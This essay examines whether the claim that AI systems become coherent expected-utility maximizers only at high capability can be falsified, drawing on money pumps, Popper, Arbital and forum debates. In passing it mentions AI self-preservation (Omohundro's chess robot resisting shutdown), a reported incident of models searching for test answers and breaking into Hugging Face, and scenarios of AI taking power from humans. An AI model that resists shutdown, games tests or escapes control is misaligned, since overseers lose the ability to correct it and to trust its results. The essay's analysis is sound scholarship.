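# Can the claim that AI becomes coherent only at higher capability be falsified?

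## What the claim says and why its testability is disputed

Most early writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence expected powerful AI systems to be coherent, meaning that they would choose as if pursuing one stable set of preferences and would not defeat their own aims. A well-known catastrophe scenario depends on this expectation. In it, a system far more capable than any human steadily pursues a slightly wrong goal on every front and overrides the people who object. A system that kept undoing its own work could still cause serious accidents, but it would have trouble taking over the world.

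Today's most prominent AI systems are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human text, and they are often inconsistent. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that when these models misbehave, their behavior is poorly thought out, changes with the wording of the request or the random seed, and almost never serves some other clear goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a narrower property, how much a model's errors vary between repeated attempts, and found that this variation makes up a larger share of the error as tasks get harder. Defenders of the older writing answer that it predicted coherence only for more capable systems. The dispute is over whether any observation could show that answer to be wrong.

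### Taxi rides and expected utility

The usual illustration of incoherence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. A traveler in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they prefer to the one they are in. After three rides, the traveler is back in Berkeley, $150 poorer and willing to repeat the trip. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it where it began, with less money.

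Yudkowsky adapted the case from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) described the same circle between Memphis, New York and Chicago, and added that anyone who spots such a circle can make money from it. But the trips alone don't prove that the traveler's preferences are incoherent. The essay *Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose makes the same trips for good reasons. An observer has to know what the traveler wanted, which is one reason rival definitions of coherence exist.

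A traveler without circular preferences could give each city a score, with higher scores for the cities they like better. Economists call this score a utility. If the traveler's preferences among three cities are circular, no such scores exist, because each city's score would have to be higher than the next one's all the way around the circle. For choices with uncertain results, the standard tool is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives an example in which an orange is worth two apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. Someone offers to take one apple from you and flip a fair coin. You get an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so accepting is the better choice.

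People fail this standard in a well-known way, the Allais paradox. In Arbital's simplified version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If U(1) and U(5) are the utilities of the two prizes and winning nothing has utility zero, the first preference requires U(1) > 0.9 × U(5). The second requires 0.09 × U(5) > 0.1 × U(1), which simplifies to 0.9 × U(5) > U(1) and contradicts the first, so nobody can hold both preferences and maximize expected utility.

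Arbital turns this into a money pump as well. A switch starts on the 10% gamble, and you pay a penny to move it to the 9% one. A roll of a ten-sided die then determines whether you can still win. If you can, you now choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You are then two pennies poorer than if you had left it alone.

### Why more capability might bring coherence

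The argument that AI systems will grow out of such behavior runs roughly as follows.

1. Incoherent choices waste things that the system itself values, as the taxi rides waste money.
2. The system, its designers or its training will tend to remove waste that is easy to see.
3. Making a system highly capable normally takes a great deal of this kind of correction.
4. Highly capable systems should therefore make few self-defeating choices that an observer could point to.

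This correction could happen even if neither the system nor anyone else had heard of expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names three ways it could happen. The system may revise its own conflicting preferences, the people and procedures that produce it may favor less wasteful versions, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. Omohundro gave a reason to expect the correction to go further in AI systems than it has in people. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect and rewrite its own design could also remove weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

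Arbital predicts only that humans will be unable to name, in advance, a large coherence violation that an advanced system will commit. If a violation is simple enough for a human to foresee, the system should easily foresee it too, and if it does real damage, it should be worth removing. This prediction doesn't require perfect rationality, which would take more computation than any real system has.

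Yudkowsky also limits the prediction to systems that are *sufficiently optimized*, meaning that they have been shaped by pressure strong and general enough to remove visibly wasteful behavior. This is different from being capable. According to Arbital, engineers might get a powerful system that stays incoherent by running fixed, known algorithms on enormous computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself. The qualification is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a capable but incoherent system could always turn out to have been insufficiently optimized.

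Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace, who defends the argument, notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and that people still fail on the Allais gambles. She does not treat this as decisive, since computers have quickly come to do things that humans took a very long time to evolve to do. But an incentive to become coherent does not guarantee coherence, and the argument does not specify how quickly it would develop.

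### Two readings of the older writing

Inconsistent language models are a problem for the older writing on AI risk only on some interpretations of it. On the *starting-assumption reading*, classical AI-risk authors assumed that AI systems are coherent from the moment they are switched on. On the *endpoint reading*, they thought AI systems eventually become coherent as developers make them more capable, and early systems may be incoherent to any degree.

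The texts give some support to each reading. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer trying to write a utility function for happiness, reducing every term to mathematical operators and memory addresses. An AI built that way would have its goal from the moment it started running. Bostrom uses the example to show how difficult the programming would be, not to predict that engineers will succeed, but a reader could easily come away with the starting-assumption reading.

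Omohundro's position is harder to classify. The lecture argues that learning and self-improvement will make almost every sufficiently powerful AI system "converge" on one architecture, with the rational economic agent as the limit of that process, which is almost exactly the endpoint reading. Yet Omohundro also defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish a goal, and warns that even a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, the paper behind the lecture, attributes such drives to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". So the systems have goals at the outset and become consistent about them later. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the standard argument similarly, with systems that have some goal-directedness and may become more strongly goal-directed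 over time.

The endpoint reading of consistency has a basis in the early texts and predates language models. The critics have a better case that the early authors simply assumed systems would have goals of their own.

Online arguments often conflate the two readings. In the discussion under *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter maintained that the arguments for doom apply to the endpoint of AI development and that current models are "messy byproducts" along the way. Another replied that describing powerful agents as approximate maximizers of expected utility is different from supposing that an AI will have an explicit utility function from the moment it is turned on.

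One plainly incoherent system is enough to refute the claim that every AI system is coherent from the start, and there are plenty among language models. The endpoint reading, on which coherence arrives only at some high level of capability, is harder to refute because an incoherent model may just be below that level. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that, on the classic view, the great improvement in models' reasoning should have brought a tendency toward maximizing, and that no such tendency appeared. Someone who holds the endpoint reading can reply that the improvement was not yet large enough, which critics see as raising the threshold after the fact.

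### Popper's criterion

The standard form of the complaint that a claim can never be proved wrong comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "The bus comes by half past eight" is falsifiable, since a passenger could see that no bus had come by then. If someone says instead that "the bus comes once the traffic is light enough" without specifying how light, a wait of any length can be blamed on the traffic.

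Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced the idea to a comparison he made in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behavior through feelings of inferiority, could not be refuted in this way. It could explain why one man drowns a child (he needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime) and why another dies trying to save one (he needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue). Adler's admirers saw confirmation everywhere. Popper concluded that confirmation counts only when the prediction could have failed, and that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. He added that admirers can always save a refuted theory by adding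 an assumption afterwards, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing.

On the endpoint reading, the claim is that AI systems are coherent above some level of capability. If no level is named, an incoherent model does not contradict the claim, because the level may be higher. A coherent model does not establish it either, since more capable ones might be incoherent again. Once someone names the level and a way of measuring coherence, a single incoherent system above that level contradicts the claim, though in practice one result would rarely be enough to reject it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper accepted that measurement error and biased observation can make a sound theory look refuted.

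An untestable claim can still be true. Popper meant his criterion to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and he accepted that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. There may well be a level of capability above which AI systems are coherent, even if nobody can say where it is. But evidence cannot support a claim that is untestable. A defender who dismisses inconsistent models as too weak to count cannot then cite a consistent model of the same ability as confirmation.

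The claim can usefully be judged by how well it guides expectations, which is a matter of degree. Grace makes a related point that coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behavior, as long as they make some behavior more likely. Likewise, evidence against the claim can be a result that the claim allows but makes unlikely, and that a rival view makes likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models of today's ability have a 95% chance of being inconsistent under a rival view and a 5% chance under the starting-assumption reading. Someone who began with even odds between the two and then found inconsistent models should lower their probability for the starting-assumption reading from 50% to 5%. If the chance under the endpoint reading is 90%, the same finding would lower the probability of that reading only from 50% to about 49%. For a more informative test, its defenders would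 have to say at what point inconsistency would begin to surprise them.

In November 2023, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a complaint that was already circulating. Language models had turned out "not very want-y", so critics asked when the people who had expected "agents", systems that pursue goals, would update their beliefs. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares called the complaint mistaken because he thought the models' lack of wants and their poor performance on long projects were the same shortcoming. The critics applied the old prediction to the models that existed then, whereas Soares applied it to systems that could complete a long project.

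## What "coherent" would have to mean for the claim to be testable

To test the old prediction, people have to agree on what it predicts as well as which systems it covers. People in this debate use "coherent" in at least five senses, and a system can be coherent in one but incoherent in another. In the loosest sense, every possible system is coherent, so no evidence could count against the claim.

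### Maximizing some utility function

The most mathematical meaning comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They proved that a system's choices between gambles maximize expected utility, for some assignment of utilities, exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness:* given any two gambles, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
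- *Transitivity:* if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence:* if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

The taxi rider violates transitivity, and most people violate independence on the Allais gambles. But whether behavior violates the axioms depends on what counts as an outcome, which the theorem leaves open. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if an outcome can be a whole history of the world, any behavior satisfies the axioms.

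For any system, we can list what it would do after every possible sequence of events. We can then define a utility function that gives a history 1 if the system's actions match the list at every step, and 0 otherwise. The system always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it maximizes this function whatever it does, even if it is a robot that twitches at random. The scoring has to be all or nothing. If each matching step earned a point, a system due to switch itself off could score higher by staying on, losing one point but earning more at later steps.

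The philosopher Adam Bales excuses circular trading in the same way. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three.

With this meaning of "coherent", no observation could contradict the claim. Shah concluded that even if you know a superintelligent system will maximize some utility function, you can't infer whether it will be goal-directed. Grace explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

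*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that a system people can *usefully* model as a utility maximizer does behave in a goal-directed way. Shah's construction is useless as a model because you have to know everything the system will do before you can write the utility function. A useful model would let an observer work out utilities from some of the system's choices and then predict the others, and those predictions could fail.

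Another fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. The taxi rider is then incoherent again, because being in Berkeley has the same utility however they got there. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found this version both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because many sensible goals concern periods of time. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment wouldn't show whether they had succeeded.

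Consistency of choices is too loose a test of coherence because an observer who sees only behavior can explain away any apparent inconsistency. The agent may be indifferent between all its options, or it may have strange beliefs that make its choices reasonable. It also never returns to exactly the same state, just as someone who takes a taxi trip that ends back at home arrives older and with memories of the trip. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people would call you inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one.

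Ngo concluded that the claim has content only if people sort outcomes by the features humans consider important and rule out bizarre beliefs and too much indifference. The claim then depends mostly on those restrictions and very little on the theorem. Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

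A commenter on Ngo's essay tried to rescue the formal version by counting two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes AI systems would treat them differently. No developer or training procedure would treat one random sequence of twitches differently from another, so the twitching robot no longer counts as maximizing anything. This definition seems reasonable, but it depends on facts about how people make AI systems, and the axioms don't include those facts.

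Yudkowsky's reply also depends on how AI systems are made. He argued that if training grades later results, it will penalize running in circles and therefore also remove any preference for circular histories. His example was the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* traces to OpenAI models searching for the answers to a test. Shah agrees that developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but he objects that this is a prediction about developers and training, which no theorem about preferences can establish. That makes the claim easier to test, because predictions about training can turn out to be false.

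The prediction assumes that the system cares about later outcomes. One commenter imagined a school class playing a pretend stock market in which every student wants the prices to show funny numbers such as 69, and none wants to finish rich. The market would be full of obvious chances to profit that nobody took. Another commenter answered that the jokers would soon run out of money, leaving consistent traders to set the prices. This would happen only if at least a few players traded consistently, whether by intention or by luck.

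### Avoiding money pumps

A stricter meaning is that nobody can run a money pump on the system. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adds that the victim must know in advance which decisions it will face, so that surprise cannot explain the loss. A tester could describe all three taxi rides to the system, offer them one at a time, and see whether it pays for all of them. The tester would first have to establish that the system values the money, because someone who hands over cash and gets nothing back may just be generous.

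Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will pass such tests and will therefore maximize expected utility. It needs three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump.
2. Advanced AI will not be open to money pumps.
3. Knowing that an AI system maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The last fails because any behavior fits some utility function. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. The closest candidate involves an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible result, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or one in a trillion. This is odd, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss. An AI built to treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way.

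The premise that AI will avoid money pumps is the one that matters most here, and Bales's case against it starts with company boards. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular, like the taxi rider's, although each director's ranking is consistent. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition. Presumably circular preferences rarely do them much harm, or the advantages of voting outweigh the harm.

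Bales thinks the same could be true of AI. Protection against money pumps is worth having only if someone is likely to run one, and that person would need to know the AI's preferences and have the goods it wants. They would usually have easier methods that could also work on an AI with perfectly coherent preferences, such as lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market.

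This protection also takes effort that developers could use to improve the system in other ways, and maximizing expected utility exactly, over a detailed picture of the world, takes an impractical amount of computation. Even an AI that designs its own successor may have a reason to keep circular preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could break the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C, but that successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers the worse option.

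Bales also cites evidence from psychology that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One explanation is that humans notice finer distinctions and form preferences about them, so they have more preferences that can conflict. Bales acknowledges that this is a weak guide to AI, but it counts against the assumption that greater intelligence always reduces incoherence.

It is still plausible that pressure on AI systems will tend to remove exploitable patterns, mainly in situations that the systems often meet and where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This more modest claim is easier to believe than complete immunity, and people can test it by checking whether serious, common mistakes disappear before minor, rare ones.

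In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different step in the argument. He claims that none of the theorems AI-risk writers cite proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be open to sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, does not mention losses. The money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the one used to argue for completeness is probably false.

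An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when offered two things. There are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either one makes you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness and cannot be an expected-utility maximizer.

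Gaps appear to be exploitable. Suppose you own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg, so you may accept. They then offer to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. You don't prefer keeping the album to making that trade, so you may accept again, and you end up with the egg and a dollar less than you started with.

But your preferences don't force you to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have given up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money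 pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they would not work against such an agent as they stand.

A system could therefore pass every money-pump test without being an expected-utility maximizer. One commenter objected that the difference is only internal, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy behaves as though it had decided that the egg and the album were equally valuable. That may be true over a single series of trades, but a tester can erase an AI system's memory of earlier offers and start again with a dollar added to the egg, then again with a dollar added to the album. An indifferent system would take the option with the extra dollar each time, but a system with a preferential gap might not.

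### Showing no large violation that people could predict

Arbital predicts that humans will be unable to name in advance a large coherence violation by an advanced system. Of these meanings of "coherent", this one is the most clearly refutable. Someone would have to write down a specific, serious mistake that the system will make, and the system would then have to make it. This test doesn't depend on how the system represents its preferences, or whether it has any.

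The restriction to large violations makes sense because no real system, with limited time to think, could be perfectly coherent. Arbital explains this with a case like the following, for which the numbers here are invented. A mathematician asks an AI how likely a certain theorem is to be true, and it answers 40%. Later a useful lemma comes up that makes the theorem look more plausible, and the AI puts the probability that the theorem and the lemma are *both* true at 60%. Two statements cannot be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, so an observer who compares the answers will find a violation, even though the AI never held both opinions at once.

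The entry also allows for incoherence that causes the system no loss. If fixing a quirk would take more computation than the fix is worth, even a very advanced system might keep it, and people might be able to predict it. This exception is sensible, but a defender of the claim could use it to dismiss any violation as too minor to matter. Testers would have to agree beforehand on how large a loss a violation must cause to count, in money, points or failed tasks, and on whether the system meets Yudkowsky's condition of being "sufficiently optimized".

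Arbital also allows that there may be a better, undiscovered theory of decision-making under which an apparent mistake would be correct. That possibility would not excuse every failure. To predict a specific incoherence on those grounds, a person would need to know the better theory and show that it led to something like the taxi circle. A system that simply wasted its money on taxis would still be strong evidence against the prediction.

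The prediction applies less clearly to failures that people find by trial and error. A team might try ten thousand questions before one makes a model contradict itself with serious consequences. They did not foresee the failure, but they can now foresee that the same model will repeat it. It seems fair to count the repetition, because the developers could have run the same search and fixed the problem.

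### Holding one goal in every situation

Catastrophe scenarios often involve an AI that has one goal and keeps it in every situation, which is a stronger condition than making no mistakes. DragonGod, a pseudonymous forum writer, calls this strong coherence in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023). Informally, a strongly coherent system has final goals that never change. More formally, its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Shah's construction does not apply to this definition because utility depends on states, but for the same reason Ngo's writer with the thousand-year book could not be strongly coherent.

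On this meaning, a highly capable system whose goals depend on its situation would contradict the claim, and DragonGod thinks humans are already such a system. Fear, play, friendship and love helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people value them for their own sake, and more in some situations than in others. DragonGod expects AI systems that learn from experience to turn out similarly, with many decision-making habits that worked in the past and that different contexts trigger. DragonGod labels the essay low-confidence speculation and asks believers in strong coherence for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater scale.

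One commenter replied that people are not strongly coherent because they are only an intermediate stage. The first species able to build computers would naturally be incoherent, and it would go on to build something more coherent. Another argued that a mind with changeable values could still build a machine with a fixed goal, for instance by putting a mind inside a loop that scores every plan and carries out the best one. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer by hand, and that the search processes that do produce intelligent systems don't produce maximizers.

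The reply about successors may well be right, but it makes the claim much harder to test. If we can always count a capable AI with shifting goals as a step toward something more coherent, then we learn little from observing one, and the claim is really about what that AI will build.

With language models, it is also unclear whether to test the model as a whole or its behavior within a single conversation. The same model may write software in one conversation, defend a new tax in a second and attack the tax in a third. It has no single goal across these conversations, but it may pursue one quite steadily within each. A commenter in a related discussion argued that tasks require coherence, whether or not minds tend toward it. Any process that finishes a long and complicated job has to direct many actions toward the same result, which is close to what Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist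 sense".

This fits language models well, and it suggests looking for coherence in a single long run of a model. But it risks making the claim true by definition. If a system counts as both capable and coherent because it finishes long tasks, then no capable system could be incoherent. To avoid this, a tester would need to measure capability and coherence separately, for example by checking whether a system that finishes long tasks also stops making circular trades.

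### Having parts that work together

In 2026, commenters on the *Hot Mess* paper by Hägele and colleagues distinguished two ideas that are often both called coherence, neither of which the paper measured. The first is having a simple, well-defined purpose. A thermostat, for example, has a much simpler purpose than Google does. The second is having parts that help one another instead of undoing one another's work, where the parts can include the same system at different times. A person with many complicated aims can still be coherent in this second sense if they organize their life so that the aims rarely conflict.

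One commenter illustrated the harm from colliding goals with two ferrets that operate a robot together. One wants to argue on the internet, and the other wants bagels. If they fight over the controls, the first drops a box of a hundred bagels to go and write a comment, and the second sells the robot's phone for $10 to buy three bagels. Both would get more of what they want by cooperating. A more familiar example is someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution without ever trying another approach.

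So an observer would look for a choice that leaves every part with less of what it wants than another available choice would have. To recognize one, the observer has to know what the parts are and what they want, which is hard in a person and harder in a neural network. It can also be unclear whether something has become less coherent or has just missed a chance to become more so. For example, a student who crams from a mathematics textbook can solve more problems than before, but the new theorems neither connect to nor conflict with anything else they know.

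Greater capability doesn't obviously bring this kind of coherence. A commenter judged that Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent. Another writer observed that people seem to become capable and coherent through different activities. They earn money, make influential friends and take courses to gain power, but go for long walks, take psychedelic mushrooms or try living differently to sort out what they want. Sorting that out can take a lifetime, and some people who try accomplish little else.

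Others doubted the contrast. One pointed out that the ambitious entrepreneurs of San Francisco are famously keen on meditation and psychedelics. The original writer suspected that they take these up after they have succeeded. Another commenter said that coherence just means not undermining your own efforts, and that effective people mostly manage this when they pursue something definite, such as making money. The two sides were discussing different properties. The original writer had defined coherence as having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes at all times, so the comparison with humans is decent evidence against expecting an AI to pursue one goal in every situation, but weaker evidence against expecting its parts to cooperate well enough to get things done.

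A testable definition must also specify how coherent an agent has to be, since a capable agent can tolerate some internal conflict. Its effort is limited, and it may gain more by working on the world than by working on itself. One commenter gave the example of an agent that is more intelligent but less coherent than a rival. If the gap in intelligence is wide enough, the first agent can permanently take power from the second without ever resolving its own internal conflicts. An agent with unlimited ambitions would have more reason to resolve them early, since it would benefit for longer.

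If this is right, highly capable AI systems may stay somewhat incoherent indefinitely, but that would not make them safe. Another commenter thought a basic argument for AI risk needs only that an AI has some opinions about how the world should be. People who build on top of an anthill rarely have one simple goal in life, but they still override what the ants want. The table shows, for each meaning of "coherent", what would refute the claim and how much the argument for AI risk relies on it.

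| What "coherent" means | What would refute the claim that highly capable AI is coherent | Does the argument for AI risk need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing some utility function | Nothing, if utility can depend on whole histories | No. It is true of harmless systems as well |
| Avoiding money pumps | A highly capable system knowingly accepts trades that cost it something it values and gain it nothing | Only in part. The system must not lose so much that its plans fail |
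| Showing no large violation that people could predict | Someone names a costly mistake beforehand, and a highly capable system makes it | Largely. A weakness that people could foresee might let them stop the system |
| Holding one goal in every situation | A highly capable system's goals keep changing with its circumstances | Only for scenarios in which one AI pursues a fixed goal for years |
| Having parts that work together | Highly capable systems undo their own work as often as weaker ones do | To a degree. The parts must cooperate long enough to finish a dangerous plan |

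## Whether the claim names a capability threshold or a date

Even if everyone agreed on one meaning of "coherent", such as never paying for a series of taxi rides that ends where it began, a tester would still have to know which AI systems the prediction covers. The main texts behind the claim give conditions under which to expect coherence, but no date. Some of these conditions are clear enough to compare with the models of late 2026, but others are too vague to tell whether a model meets them.

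### Named and unnamed thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at or above which someone predicts coherence. The claim can come with one or without one:

- *Without a threshold:* there is some level of capability above which every AI system is coherent.
- *With a threshold:* every AI system above level L is coherent, where L is a level that someone has named.

One clearly incoherent system above capability level L refutes the claim that AI is coherent above L. If the claim names no level, no finite number of incoherent systems can refute it, because a defender can always place the level just above the most capable one. Likewise, no observation can refute "AI will be coherent some day" unless the claim includes a deadline, such as 2035.

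A defender can make a testable claim without knowing the exact capability level, by giving rough probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender is 80% sure there is a level above which AI is coherent. If that level exists, they think there is a 60% chance it is below the ability to do a month of an engineer's work unaided, and a 90% chance it is below the ability to run a company. Suppose also that if no such level exists, capable systems are certain to be incoherent.

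If a system that can do the month of work turns out to be incoherent, only 40% of the defender's possible thresholds are left. The claim then has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of the probability, against 0.2 for its denial, so the defender's confidence should fall from 80% to 0.32 / 0.52, or about 62%. If the incoherent system could run a company, the claim would have only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and confidence should fall to about 29%. This works only if the defender gives the percentages beforehand and sticks to them, because someone who decides after each result that the threshold was probably higher can stay at 80% forever.

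The word "level" is also a problem because it suggests that capability is a single quantity. In November 2026 the AI evaluation nonprofit METR updated its tests of how well models do work that takes people a long time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such a model could be above the threshold at programming and below it at judging research. Anyone who names a threshold has to specify the kind of ability as well as the amount.

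### The circularity in "sufficiently optimized"

In Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the claim, on Arbital, coherence depends on optimization "strong enough and general enough" to reliably eliminate a behavior when a clearly better alternative is easy to compute. Read literally, the statement describes sufficient optimization by its result, the removal of visible waste, and then predicts that sufficiently optimized agents will show no visible waste.

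The claim that AI becomes coherent only at higher capability can be falsified only if it includes a specific capability threshold. Without one, a defender of the claim can dismiss any incoherent system as not yet capable enough.

The equivalent for AI would be to describe the training without looking at the behavior it produced. A tester could record how much computing power the developers used, how many kinds of task the system practiced, and whether its scores suffered when it wasted money or time. Only then would the tester look for circular trades. Nobody has proposed what levels of these would make a system "sufficiently" optimized, but people can at least measure them.

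Another test is whether the correction spreads to mistakes the system wasn't trained on. If developers train a system to refuse circular taxi rides and it then refuses them, they have learned very little. But if the training pressure was general, the system should also stop paying pennies to flip the switch back and forth in the Allais gambles. If it keeps paying, a defender could answer that the training was not general enough. But then "general" would mean little more than "covering each mistake separately", and the argument would give no reason to expect coherence beyond the mistakes developers had already thought of.

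### Arbital's exceptions and the 75% estimate

The Arbital entry allows for exceptions, including harmless quirks, undiscovered theories of decision-making, powerful systems that nobody has optimized enough, and training that is strong enough to produce an advanced agent but certain to overlook some particular incoherence. In the last case, the agent would also have to tolerate the incoherence, or it would modify itself to remove it. The entry also describes it as highly probable that at least some highly optimized minds would systematically look incoherent to humans, because so many designs for a mind are possible.

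This last exception makes the claim one about what happens by default. Refuting it would require showing that most kinds of powerful system are incoherent, and a single example would not be enough. The entry treats the claim as uncertain and warns developers not to rely on AI becoming coherent unless they have other safeguards.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for listing these exceptions before anyone had a counterexample, but it isn't always clear what they cover. One exception is a powerful system that comes from running known algorithms on enormous computing power and that cannot modify itself. Developers make language models by running a well-known training algorithm on enormous computing power, and they usually fix the model's parameters afterwards, so the exception might seem to cover every such model. But training sets billions of parameters whose workings nobody fully understands, and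 it is odd to call the result a known algorithm. If the exception does cover language models, their incoherence doesn't test the prediction.

A companion entry, Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, last updated in 2015, proposes that agents powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives will have gone through strong, general optimization. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of 75%. The entry says this could happen either because every practical method of making a powerful agent involves a great deal of optimization, or because an agent that has become powerful enough will optimize itself. Developers would have to avoid both to end up with a powerful agent that is not highly optimized, and the entry suggests that preventing self-optimization is harder.

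Together, the two entries imply that agents powerful enough to matter will probably be coherent. Yudkowsky's 75% and two invented numbers illustrate how strong this prediction is. If a highly optimized agent has a 5% chance of being visibly incoherent, and a powerful agent that is not highly optimized has a 50% chance, then the overall chance for a powerful agent is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 16%. Finding a visibly incoherent powerful agent would therefore be surprising, and it would favor a rival view that put the chance at, say, 60%.

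However, someone who believed both entries could explain the surprise and still have little doubt that optimization brings coherence. About three quarters of that 16% (0.125 out of 0.1625) comes from agents that are not highly optimized, so this person would conclude that the agent was probably one of those.

"Powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives" describes a level of capability, but the entry gives no way to recognize an agent that has reached it. A catastrophe would show that one had, but too late to be useful. The entry also says that such agents will optimize themselves after they reach the threshold, but not how long this takes, so an incoherent agent just above the threshold would not contradict the claim.

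Readers also had trouble with the word "optimized". One commenter would have put the probability above 95% on an intuitive reading, reasoning that nobody creates a powerful agent by accident, but could not see why known algorithms were an exception. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is a known algorithm and is extremely well optimized for its job. Another reader asked whether "general" optimization meant improvement in many respects, and if so, which ones. If readers can't agree on whether the entry's own example meets the condition, they are unlikely to agree on whether a new language model does.

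### Yudkowsky's prediction of 2021

Yudkowsky came closer to naming a threshold in September 2021, in a written conversation with Ngo about how much expected-utility theory can tell us about AI. Ngo kept asking for predictions that the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky offered one about a neural network that developers train until it "starts solving lots of novel problems". He expected such a network to value outcomes to different degrees, give different weights to the ways events could unfold, and multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. He said it would do this "by default, usually, roughly".

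This prediction is about coherence in something like the expected-utility sense, and it applies to the type of system that developers now build. Its condition is something the system can do, so an observer doesn't have to decide whether anyone has optimized the network sufficiently. The prediction is still loose, because "usually" allows for exceptional networks, "roughly" allows for imperfect multiplication, and "by default" allows for developers who deliberately prevent it. But Yudkowsky would be wrong if most networks that solved many new problems divided their effort in ways that had little to do with the value and likelihood of the results.

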